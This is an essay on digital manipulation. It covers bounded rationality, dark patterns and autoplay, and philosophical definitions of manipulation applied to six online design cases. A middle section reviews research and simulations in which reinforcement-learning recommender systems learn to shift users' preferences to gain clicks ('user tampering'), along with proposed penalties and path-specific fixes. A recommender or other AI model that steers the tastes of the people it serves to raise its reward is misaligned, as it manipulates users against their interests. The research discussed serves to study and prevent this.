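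Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic is rational or irrational only in relation to an environment. Simon had made a similar point by comparing rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the mind's limits and the structure of the environment. Taking the first acceptable film on a page is sensible if good films usually appear near the top. Gigerenzer also prefers teaching people to steering them. For instance, people reason better about a medical test when a doctor tells them how many patients out of a thousand are ill and test positive, rather than giving them percentages.

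This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every shortcut as a defect. But the German students did well because nobody had tried to mislead them by controlling which cities they had heard of. Companies, by contrast, routinely pay to make their brands familiar. A platform controls both the cues its users rely on, such as position, and how well those cues track quality. It could build trust in its top results and then sell the top places to advertisers. Users who kept choosing the first result would then do worse than before, even though they were no less rational.

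As with dark patterns, A/B testing can produce such a mismatch without anyone looking for it. A/B testing also keeps improvements that users welcome. A search engine that put poor results first would lose customers, so competition offers some protection where users can notice a decline and leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, though, the user doesn't leave until she has lost nearly all her benefit.

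The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges give people reasons rather than working around their reason. An employer who makes one pension plan the default is in effect recommending it, and has probably thought about pensions for longer than a new employee. An employee who accepts the default is then responding to evidence, even if she does it quickly. Bonicalzi and colleagues cite Levy's 2017 work for the related idea that nudges might make people more responsive to evidence.

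Levy's argument fits some defaults much better than others. A traveller who leaves an airline's pre-ticked insurance box alone because she takes the tick as advice has reason to untick it once she learns that the airline ticked it to earn a commission. But if she never looked at the box, she wasn't acting on advice. Even if she does take the tick as advice, the airline may be giving her a bad reason, which is closer to deception than to rational persuasion. Autoplay is a harder case for Levy. It might suggest that the next episode is worth watching, but in the Netflix trial a slight pause was enough to shorten sessions, which seems to have more to do with inertia than with losing a recommendation.

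### Shared and individual vulnerability

Everyone settles for good-enough options, leaves defaults alone and finds it hard to stop doing something pleasant. Other vulnerabilities come from a person's age, mood or circumstances. Regulators worry most about adolescents. Wiesboeck, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a World Health Organization report on Europe in which 11 per cent of adolescents reported problematic use. That is a large number of teenagers, but most did not report it, so age alone is a crude guide to who needs protection.

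People's vulnerabilities change with their moods and circumstances. A man who ignores gambling advertisements all year may respond to one in the week he loses his job. A recommender system can adapt to this change without data on his employment, just as Netflix's software picked up a pattern that correlated with race. For example, people who suddenly start browsing at three in the morning may stay longer if they see a certain kind of video, and the system needs only that pattern. A temporary vulnerability is also hard to notice, because the man's friends see different feeds and cannot warn him.

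Averages can hide who is affected. If a new design leads 90 out of 100 users to watch one minute less each day and the other ten to watch half an hour more, average viewing rises by 2.1 minutes and the design wins its test, even though most users watch less. The result would be the same if the ten were children, insomniacs or people going through a divorce.

The two kinds of vulnerability also overlap. Everyone has limited self-control, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that some people lose a few minutes a day to this limit and others more than an hour. A designer who knows only that a feature relies on a universal human limit therefore does not know how much harm it will do, or to whom.

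### When using a limit becomes manipulation

An influence can use people's limitations without being manipulative. Someone who puts the main warning at the top of a safety leaflet is relying on readers' short attention. The tool in the phone experiment relied on inertia by making participants wait until the next day to change most limits, and they valued it for that delay. If every use of a limitation were manipulative, nearly all layout would be manipulative.

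A more useful test is to ask what the person would do without the limit. A reader with unlimited time would still heed the warning on the leaflet. A traveller who had noticed the insurance box might well have unticked it. The woman on the sofa would have said no if someone had asked her at eleven whether she wanted another ninety minutes of videos. In the last two cases, the design works only because of the limit, and it produces a result the person would have rejected. That is a good reason to suspect that the design misuses the way the person decides.

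It is not yet proof of manipulation. A careless web designer can hide a button by accident. An employer may enrol staff in a pension for their own good, even though some of them, on reflection, would rather have the money now. Whether an accident or a kind motive matters depends on what the misuse consists of. The test also treats the woman's answer at eleven o'clock as fixed, but she might say yes after a year of such evenings.

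## How a recommender system can come to change what its users want

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed her. The woman on the sofa would have undergone one if a year of late-night videos left her with no wish to stop at eleven. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others, because the service has more videos that suit them or because people with strong tastes click more reliably. A system that is rewarded for every click over a long period can therefore earn more reward if its users' tastes shift toward wants that are easier to satisfy.

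### One click or a long sequence

A short-sighted recommender system picks the item with the best immediate prospects and ignores its effect on later choices, while a far-sighted system picks the item that begins the most rewarding sequence. Engineers usually build far-sighted systems with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the largest total reward. The system's horizon is the number of steps counted in that total.

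Suppose a system shows a user three items, each either calm or sensational. She clicks a calm item with probability 0.6 and a sensational one with probability 0.5. Once she has seen a sensational item, the probability that she clicks each later sensational item rises to 0.8.

| Items shown | First click | Second click | Third click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm, calm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
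| Calm, sensational, sensational | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Sensational, sensational, sensational | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The short-sighted system shows a calm item because 0.6 is higher than 0.5. Her tastes stay the same, so it shows two more, for an expected total of 1.8 clicks. The far-sighted system compares whole sequences. It gives up 0.1 of a click at the first step to gain 0.2 at each of the next two, for an expected total of 2.1. Engineers often reduce the weight of later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. Here the factor would have to be below about 0.37 for the far-sighted system to choose calm items.

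The arithmetic does not make the change a bad one, since the same numbers would fit a listener who finds opera dull until she has heard one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples look welcome. They also prove a general version of the result for cases with a single irreversible change. If the system's average reward from a user is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the system's best strategy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change.

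A short horizon gives only partial protection. If a sensational item reached the user by accident, the short-sighted system would show her nothing else from then on, because the click probability of 0.8 would now exceed 0.6. Some harmful influence also increases clicks only in the short run. Suppose a misleading headline gets a click with probability 0.7 but annoys the user so much that she clicks on everything afterwards with probability 0.4. The short-sighted system uses the headline, whereas a system that plans over three steps avoids it, because it would yield an expected 1.5 clicks instead of 1.8. A longer horizon thus removes some incentives to influence people, although it creates others. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

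### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a way to find such incentives before training a system. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow means that one thing affects another, except that an arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it makes that decision.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents a causal diagram of a news feed. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs separate circles for users' actual interests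 and their recorded clicks. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change what they care about.

A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if a path of arrows runs from the system's action to its reward through that thing. In the three-step example, one such path is:

first item shown → user's taste for sensational items → click on the second item → reward

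The short-sighted system cannot gain reward by changing her taste, because it counts only her click on the first item, which comes before any change.

The path shows that the system could affect its reward through her taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if such a path exists and some change in the user's interests would raise the expected reward. They say that a system "exploits" user tampering only if the same training would have made it behave differently in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The far-sighted system meets this stricter condition, because it would have shown calm items if the probability for sensational ones had stayed at 0.5 whatever the user saw.

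An incentive to shift preferences does not show that a system acts on it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give several reasons why it might not: the system may have too little data or training, its model may be too simple, or its training may settle on a strategy that is merely good. People may also be too hard to change for the attempt to pay. (Whether a system that does learn such a strategy intends anything is a separate question.)

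### Two simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find the strategy in a small simulation. The system made 30 consecutive recommendations to a simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on each source. A "strong left" user, for instance, started at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for the other two. The simulation included one way for recommendations to change users, loosely modelled on studies of social media. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

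The system learned a strategy with roughly three phases. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the session to learn what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles, and by then they were more partisan and clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, because nothing it could show would make that user click more. The same phases appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

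This establishes that ordinary reinforcement learning can discover user tampering without being instructed to. It is little evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers built in the effect that the system exploited. They also used a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, a guarantee no large platform can count on. A cruder strategy earned similar rewards by picking sources at random for ten steps and then sticking with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training led to tampering anyway. But the comparison suggests that a company would lose little by ruling tampering out, at least in this simulated world.

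Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect the preference shifts a recommender would cause before it goes live, and to train recommenders that avoid them. Because preferences cannot be observed directly, they trained a model on which items past users saw and which they chose, so that it could estimate each user's preferences well enough to predict the next choice. Engineers can then use the model to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender.

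To decide which changes to worry about, Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They do not try to define a bad shift directly. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is "natural" drift, the way tastes would change if the user saw a random selection of items, which stands in for having no recommender. The method estimates how much the user would have valued her chosen items if she had those safe tastes instead. A penalised system earns rewards for suiting her initial and natural tastes as well as her current ones.

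The researchers tested this on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. They made users with certain other tastes more predictable, and so more profitable, which meant that a system that planned ahead could gain by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of tastes.

| System | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
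|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by moving users towards a narrow range of tastes, where they chose items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept tastes much closer to where they began, but it reduced engagement by 30 per cent, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. In a more realistic version, where the system trained on the inferred model of users, the loss was 14 per cent, and few companies would voluntarily accept either.

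The researchers say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. They also assumed they knew how people with fixed tastes choose between items. Like the tampering study, this is early work on simulated people.

### What tests on live services have measured

Companies have since deployed far-sighted systems. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Pinterest on 40 million users that compared a short-sighted ranking system with one trained by reinforcement learning to increase the number of videos people save over a whole session. With the far-sighted system, users watched 8.85 per cent more videos and saved 3.69 per cent more. Its discount factor was 0.75, well above the 0.37 at which the system in the three-step example starts to favour sensational items.

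Other tests measure effects beyond a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system built to strengthen users' long-term ties to particular authors raised average watch time on the Chinese video service Kuaishou by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. On a service that large, even this small gain in retention is worth having. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest engineers credit a recommendation with the engagement that follows it, and report gains in trials lasting three to four weeks.

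All three measured what people did, not whether what they wanted had changed. Ben Ayed and colleagues report an increase in "user satisfaction", which they measured by counting videos watched and saved. Their system also had little chance to learn how to change lasting tastes, because it trained on simulated sessions in which a user's recent history altered her next response but the description of her general interests stayed fixed.

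More engagement can also come from better information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on film recommendations, found that a large part of their influence came from the information they gave people about the films. If someone watches a Korean thriller because a recommendation convinced her that she would like it, her beliefs about the film have changed, but her taste for thrillers may not have.

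The most detailed evidence of a live system changing its own behaviour comes from a campaign of bedtime reminders on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between one and five in the morning for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

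About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. During the campaign week, the first group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than the second group's, and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. The difference in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the boost was responsible.

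Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. The system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that these users liked them. The campaign showed them one, they responded, and the system adjusted its recommendations. For the next eight weeks, the first group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, and a smaller share of books, farming and cars. The changes were small. Games, which gained the most, rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of recommended videos. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain more.

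On this account, the system discovered wants that users already had, which is plausible, but the data do not exclude other explanations. Users also became more likely to play the videos they were shown, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but admit that they cannot fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform. Habit may also have contributed. Users who stayed up later for a week might have continued after the original cause was gone, just as people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment kept using apps less after the payments stopped. And if people watch different things at three in the morning than at noon, extra night-time viewing would by itself change the mix of videos watched. If the system discovered existing wants, it is also odd that the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58 per cent in the weeks after the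 campaign, much less than the share of games.

The experiment shows that a brief change to a feed can alter what people see and do for weeks. It does not show user tampering, since a system that only updates its estimates after each response would produce the same result. To show tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, researchers would have to compare the live system with one trained as if recommendations had no effect on preferences. They would need the company's help, and Carroll and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper that companies rarely permit research that might embarrass them. In the same paper, they warn that if a company keeps retraining short-sighted systems and selects whichever version is most profitable over several months, it may end up with one that shifts preferences profitably, even though no version was trained to plan ahead.

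### Changed compared with what?

Even with full access, researchers would have to decide what to compare a user with. The simplest comparison is with the person she was before, but people also change without the system's influence, and some changes are good. A news feed that left its readers' beliefs unchanged would be useless. A system that served only a user's initial tastes would also hold her to them, still showing her recipes after a friend had interested her in politics.

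Natural drift, meaning how she would have changed without the system, is meant to solve this. But "without the system" could mean a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and each would change her differently. The three-step example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a random feed shows calm and sensational items equally often. The chance that the user has already seen a sensational item is then one half at the second step and three quarters at the third, so her average probability of clicking a sensational item rises from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.725. In the table, the two main strategies are judged against these tastes.

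| Items shown | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calm | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All sensational | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

The sensational sequence is clearly worse by her initial tastes, but slightly better than the calm one by the tastes she would have developed under a random feed, because the random feed would probably have changed her too. If only one item in ten were sensational, the last figure would drop to about 1.59 and the sensational sequence would look bad again. The result depends on what is in the pool, and creators fill the pool with whatever the existing recommender rewards.

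Natural drift can also be harmful. A man whose friends are drawing him into a conspiracy theory would drift towards it without any recommender. A feed that encouraged this would count as safe, while one that showed him good evidence against the theory would look suspicious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their set of safe shifts was incomplete and would sometimes penalise harmless systems. These errors are tolerable if a departure from the safe shifts only prompts someone to investigate. They matter more once engineers build the penalty into training, because the system then avoids good changes along with bad ones and nobody reviews the individual cases.

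*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a design that removes the reward for influence instead of penalising change. Engineers mark part of the user's state, such as her preferences, as "delicate", and the system gets no credit for reward it obtains by altering that part. In the three-step example, the system would be rewarded as if the click probability for sensational items were still 0.5. Its expected reward would then be 1.5 for sensational items and 1.8 for calm ones, so it would show calm ones. The system could still change her tastes by accident, but it would no longer be rewarded for doing so. Engineers would still have to specify which parts of a person are delicate and how those parts would have developed otherwise.

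Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight goals that a designer might set for a system whose users can change, including one based on how users would drift naturally, and find that every one either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most cautious proposal allows a strategy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out turning someone into a conspiracy theorist, because his present self would object, but it also rules out steering a convinced conspiracy theorist away from conspiracy content if he objects. When a person's possible selves disagree this sharply, the system may be unable to do anything.

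Companies could instead ask users what they want to become. The 2023 paper suggests that Facebook might ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and have the recommender take their answers into account. Facebook could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Answers given afterwards are weaker evidence, since a system that can change what people want may also change what they approve of. But people who answer in advance cannot know which of their later interests they will be glad to have acquired.

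## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A complete record of how a feed changed someone's tastes would still leave open whether the feed had manipulated her. A friend who takes her to the opera may change her tastes too. The answer depends on how the influence worked on her, and philosophers have several rival accounts of which ways of working count as manipulation. Six digital cases help to test them:

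- A film service sorts comedies by length because the user asked for short ones, and gives that reason above the list.
- Autoplay starts another episode at eleven, when the viewer had decided to stop.
- A hotel website displays "only two left" when forty rooms are free.
- An advertiser uses a platform's data to show a girl diet pills at a moment when she feels like a failure.
- An app asks its user every day to turn on notifications, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "not now".
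- A shop's website preselects slow delivery. A line beside the box explains that this cuts emissions and that one tap changes it.

This analysis assumes that someone at each company chose the design and knew why it worked. Systems without such a person raise a separate problem, which Michael Klenk tries to solve by treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is covert, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They think this explains why people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them. Someone who gives in to a threat may be furious, but she knew at the time why she was giving in.

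The diet-pill advert shows the appeal of this account. It looks to the girl like any other advert, and she can't see from her screen that the advertiser chose when to show it to her. If she knew, she might well distrust the advert.

Guilt trips are much harder to reconcile with the view that manipulation must be hidden. Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father's real objection is the cost, but he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels. Barnhill points out that Janice may be fully aware of what her father is doing and how, and still give in.

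Susser and colleagues suspect that people like Janice's father are trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that once a target notices an influence, she can take it into account like any other fact. On their view, people may call the father manipulative because he often attempts manipulation, but strictly speaking he succeeds only if Janice doesn't realise what he is doing. This account fits the many targets who recognise a guilt trip and ignore it, but not Janice, who recognises it and cancels her holiday anyway.

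Another reply, from Radim Belohrad, is that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence. He argues that they always pretend to have aims other than their real ones. That is true of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while persuading him that his wife is unfaithful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide that aim. The aim of the app that asks about notifications every day is just as obvious.

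Autoplay is hard to classify on this account for a different reason. The countdown is visible, but the viewer may not notice that it works through her inertia. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because the placement is meant to use a bias without customers' awareness, even though anyone can see the fruit. By that reasoning, autoplay might be manipulative too. But a viewer who asked herself why she was still watching would quickly find the answer.

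### Bypassing reason and impairing it

Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so perhaps it bypasses the target's reason altogether. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as people imagine, but it almost certainly does not.

This idea excludes most of what people call manipulation if it is taken strictly. The hotel customer reasons competently from "only two left" to "I should book now", and the false notice wouldn't work if she couldn't. But if the idea covers any influence that isn't purely rational, it includes too much. A parent who asks a child "How would you feel if she did that to you?" appeals to feeling as much as to argument, and few people would call that manipulation.

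Joseph Raz's formulation is broader: manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Several later philosophers have developed this into the view that manipulation makes someone's reasoning worse instead of bypassing it. Jason Hanna holds that the manipulator intentionally uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. Moti Gorin holds that manipulative influence deliberately fails to track reasons, and that it can do so even when it leads to the right action. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Barnhill cites Gorin's example of a son who tricks his mother into going to hospital. She has good reason to go, but the trick might have worked just as well if she had been healthy.

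Massimo Renzo's version, published in 2025, is the most developed. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. She can still reason, and the manipulator makes use of that ability. This account fits the hotel notice exactly, and it fits autoplay when a viewer has good reasons to stop and the design makes it harder for her to act on them.

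It is hard to say which reasons count. The girl has no good reason to buy diet pills if they are useless or dangerous, but buying them may make sense to her given how she feels and what she believes. A defender of Renzo could appeal to the reasons the girl would recognise if she were calm and well informed. That gives a sensible result here, but someone then has to judge what she would think in that state.

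Sunstein's related account depends more on the situation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In an earlier version, he wrote that manipulation does not "sufficiently" engage that capacity. The qualifier matters because some situations call for little deliberation. Making a friend laugh at a joke, for example, is not manipulation. Choosing a film may not call for much deliberation either, but taking out a loan does. A five-second countdown to the next episode could therefore be acceptable on a streaming service, while the same countdown to a signed contract on a lender's website would not be.

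### Trickery

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) begins with eight examples that he thought any account of manipulation should cover. They include a swindler who poses as a policeman, Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread, and an adult who sulks until a friend gives in. In another, students supposedly trained the psychologist B. F. Skinner to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

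Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. Desires should match a person's own judgement about what she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most.

A manipulator can therefore succeed without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully. His reminder is true but has nothing to do with the holidays. The diet-pill advertiser does something similar, except that the girl's mood was already low.

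This account separates manipulative appeals to emotion from honest ones well. Barnhill contrasts Janice's cancelled holiday with a case in which Janice has embezzled money and her father makes her feel guilty enough to return it. Her father works on her guilt for a whole weekend in both cases, but the guilt is deserved only in the second. In another pair, a homeowner bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will like the house, and a bakery puts fresh cookies by an open window. Barnhill calls only the homeowner manipulative, because a pleasant smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house. A mouth-watering photograph on a food delivery app is like the bakery's cookies, while a photograph of a happy family on a page that sells risky investments is closer to the homeowner's.

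Claudia Mills offers a narrower version, in which the manipulator presents bad reasons disguised as good ones. This fits the hotel notice, but Barnhill objects that the homeowner doesn't offer the smell as a reason. An autoplay countdown isn't offered as a reason either.

Barnhill mostly accepts Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. Suppose an adviser tells a president that starting a war will help him win re-election, and the president starts one. The president's motives fall well short of the ideal, yet the adviser has only told him something he wanted to know. Barnhill therefore adds that the departure from the ideal must be of a kind that is typically not in the target's self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the case at hand. She also excludes outright lies, and admits that this exclusion may look ad hoc. On her account, the hotel's false notice would be a lie and not manipulation.

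Nagging is a problem for every version. A user who taps "yes" at the thirtieth request for notifications need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle's discussion of sulking suggests a reply. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and when it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. Nagging may also make a request seem more important than it is. That is plausible when a friend nags, but much less plausible for a pop-up that the user has dismissed as unimportant 29 times and accepts only to be rid of it.

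### Whose standard decides what is faulty

If manipulation means inducing faulty states of mind, the definition needs a standard for which states are faulty. In 1996 Noggle chose the influencer's own standard. He decided against an objective standard because he doubted that there is a fact about whether anger or mere annoyance is appropriate, and against the target's standard because he thought influencers often can't know the target's ideals. His choice also makes manipulation similar to lying, since a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false. Noggle accepted the consequence that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is justified does not manipulate people by stirring it up.

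Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that this standard fails to identify some manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group, meaning to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes that fear and submission are ideal for her, so by his own ideals he isn't leading her astray. Werner also imagines Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. Under this standard, Egon never counts as a manipulator, whatever he does to use them. The more self-centred someone's idea of what is good for others, the less likely the standard is to count that person as a manipulator.

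The standard can also classify innocent conduct as manipulation. Suppose that one day, out of professional habit, the principal treats the student with respect and helps her to learn. Under this standard, he would be manipulating her, because he believes that education is bad for her.

Noggle conceded that outsiders would find it hard to detect manipulation as he defines it, and hoped that people would examine their own intentions instead. Werner replies that Noggle's account gives them too little guidance, because it doesn't specify how far to adopt another person's values when judging what is ideal for that person. Someone who imagines being in the other person's place but keeps her own values ignores what matters to the other person, but if she adopts all of the other person's values, the standard is no longer hers.

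The influencer's standard gives strange results when applied to companies. Suppose two video services use the same autoplay, but the managers of one sincerely believe that people's lives go better the more they watch, while the managers of the other know that their viewers regret staying up. By that standard, only the second service would be manipulating anyone, and neither a viewer nor a regulator could tell which one it was from what the services do.

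Hanna prefers an objective standard, which avoids these results. But Werner notes that, under this standard, someone could manipulate a friend by moving her towards an attitude they both sincerely consider ideal after serious reflection. There may also be no objective fact about how sad a film ought to make its audience. Using the target's own standard instead can miss manipulation. If Janice already thinks she deserves to feel guilty about everything, a person who exploits her guilt doesn't move her away from any ideal she holds.

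In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to judge individuals and an objective one to decide public policy. Werner objects that nothing would then connect the two uses of "manipulation". The division still seems reasonable for digital designs, since how much to blame a designer is a different question from what the design does to people. An objective standard is also easier to apply to some designs than the philosophical examples suggest. The number of free hotel rooms can be checked. With autoplay, the relevant fact is the viewer's own decision to stop, so the standard can be applied without deciding how late adults should go to bed.

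### Pressure short of coercion

Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug to avoid displeasing the doctor. The example suggests a scale of pressure, on which rational persuasion exerts none, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation falls in between. This view easily accounts for nagging and emotional blackmail, which are hard to explain if manipulation is defined as trickery.

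Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp, for example, also recognise the manipulation of information and of psychological processes.

A more serious objection is that some pressure is neither coercive nor manipulative. Barnhill imagines that you and a stranger grab the same ten-dollar coat at a clearance sale. The stranger glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't expect violence, but you let go. Barnhill calls this intimidation. It isn't manipulation, because the stranger overpowered your will instead of shaping it.

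Joel Rudinow had already proposed in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. The stranger in the shop knows nothing about you and is not aiming at any particular weakness. Whether the notification requests are manipulative would depend on why the designers chose to ask daily. If they did so because they had found that most people tire of refusing after a month, they would be exploiting that fatigue. A single reminder about a feature that the user may have missed would not be manipulative.

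### Inducing mistakes

Noggle (2025) defines manipulation as inducing mistakes. This offers an explanation of why people use one word for both trickery and pressure, which seem to have little in common. A definition that simply joined the two with an "or" would not explain this. Noggle, who restates his explanation in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), argues that manipulative pressure works only when it gets someone to act from weakness of will, that is, against her own judgement about what is best. Weakness of will is a mistake, just as a false belief is, so the definition covers both pressure and trickery.

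On this account, autoplay manipulated the woman on the sofa if it induced her lapse and did not merely allow it.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will, and giving in can be sensible. The patient may rightly think that a good relationship with the doctor is worth more than avoiding the drug. The problem extends to another of Barnhill's examples. You and your partner are discussing whether to go camping, and you don't want to. Your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you agree rather than disappoint them. Their disappointment is a real reason to go, so it is hard to say what mistake you made.

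Noggle could answer that your partner manipulated the situation, not you. Many philosophers draw that distinction, and Barnhill puts the camping trip aside for a similar reason. But arranging situations is part of a digital service designer's job. When a messaging app shows senders that their messages have been read, ignoring a message becomes ruder. A recipient who replies at midnight to avoid giving offence may be right that silence would offend. A theory that identifies manipulation only by the mistakes it causes would miss the app's role in that reply.

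### A concept with blurred edges

Cohen concludes from the many counterexamples that manipulation has no strict definition. Felicia Ackerman had reached a similar conclusion in 1995. She listed features such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and argued that none is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Barnhill found this view tempting, although she proposed a definition of her own.

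Cohen's 2025 version is more elaborate. To see an influence as manipulation, he argues, is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more of the following features the influence has, and the more strongly it has them:

- The influencer intends to operate the person in this way.
- The influence works by getting into the person's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
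- It is not transparent.
- It has effects that the person doesn't want.
- It differs from what people would expect in the situation.

Cases then lie on a continuum, with no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. This explains why each definition fits some examples well and others badly. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen adds that deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy are each absent from some cases.

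Cohen's concept of manipulation may cover too much. It includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly, which most people would call tact. He can reply that such cases are far from the clearest examples of manipulation, and that people can use the concept without agreeing on its exact boundary, just as they use the word "tall" without agreeing on a minimum height.

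The last feature is a bigger problem for digital cases. Viewers did not expect autoplay when it was new. Now that they do, it departs less from what is normal and so counts as somewhat less manipulative, although it may keep just as many people awake. If all companies adopted a practice, they could make it look innocent. In Cohen's defence, expectation is only one of six features, and people who expect a trick are sometimes better at resisting it.

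### How the accounts judge the six cases

The table applies each account to the six designs. It assumes that the designers did not sincerely believe the results were good for users, so Noggle's 1996 standard does not exempt them. "Bypassing" means avoiding reason altogether, and "impairing" is used in Renzo's sense. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree, so the entries for Cohen show how closely each design resembles clear cases.

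| Account | Ranked list | Autoplay | False "two left" | Low-mood advert | Repeated requests | Declared default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bypassing reason | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Impairing reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
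| Inducing mistakes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| No strict definition | Barely | Partly | Closely | Closely | Partly | Barely |

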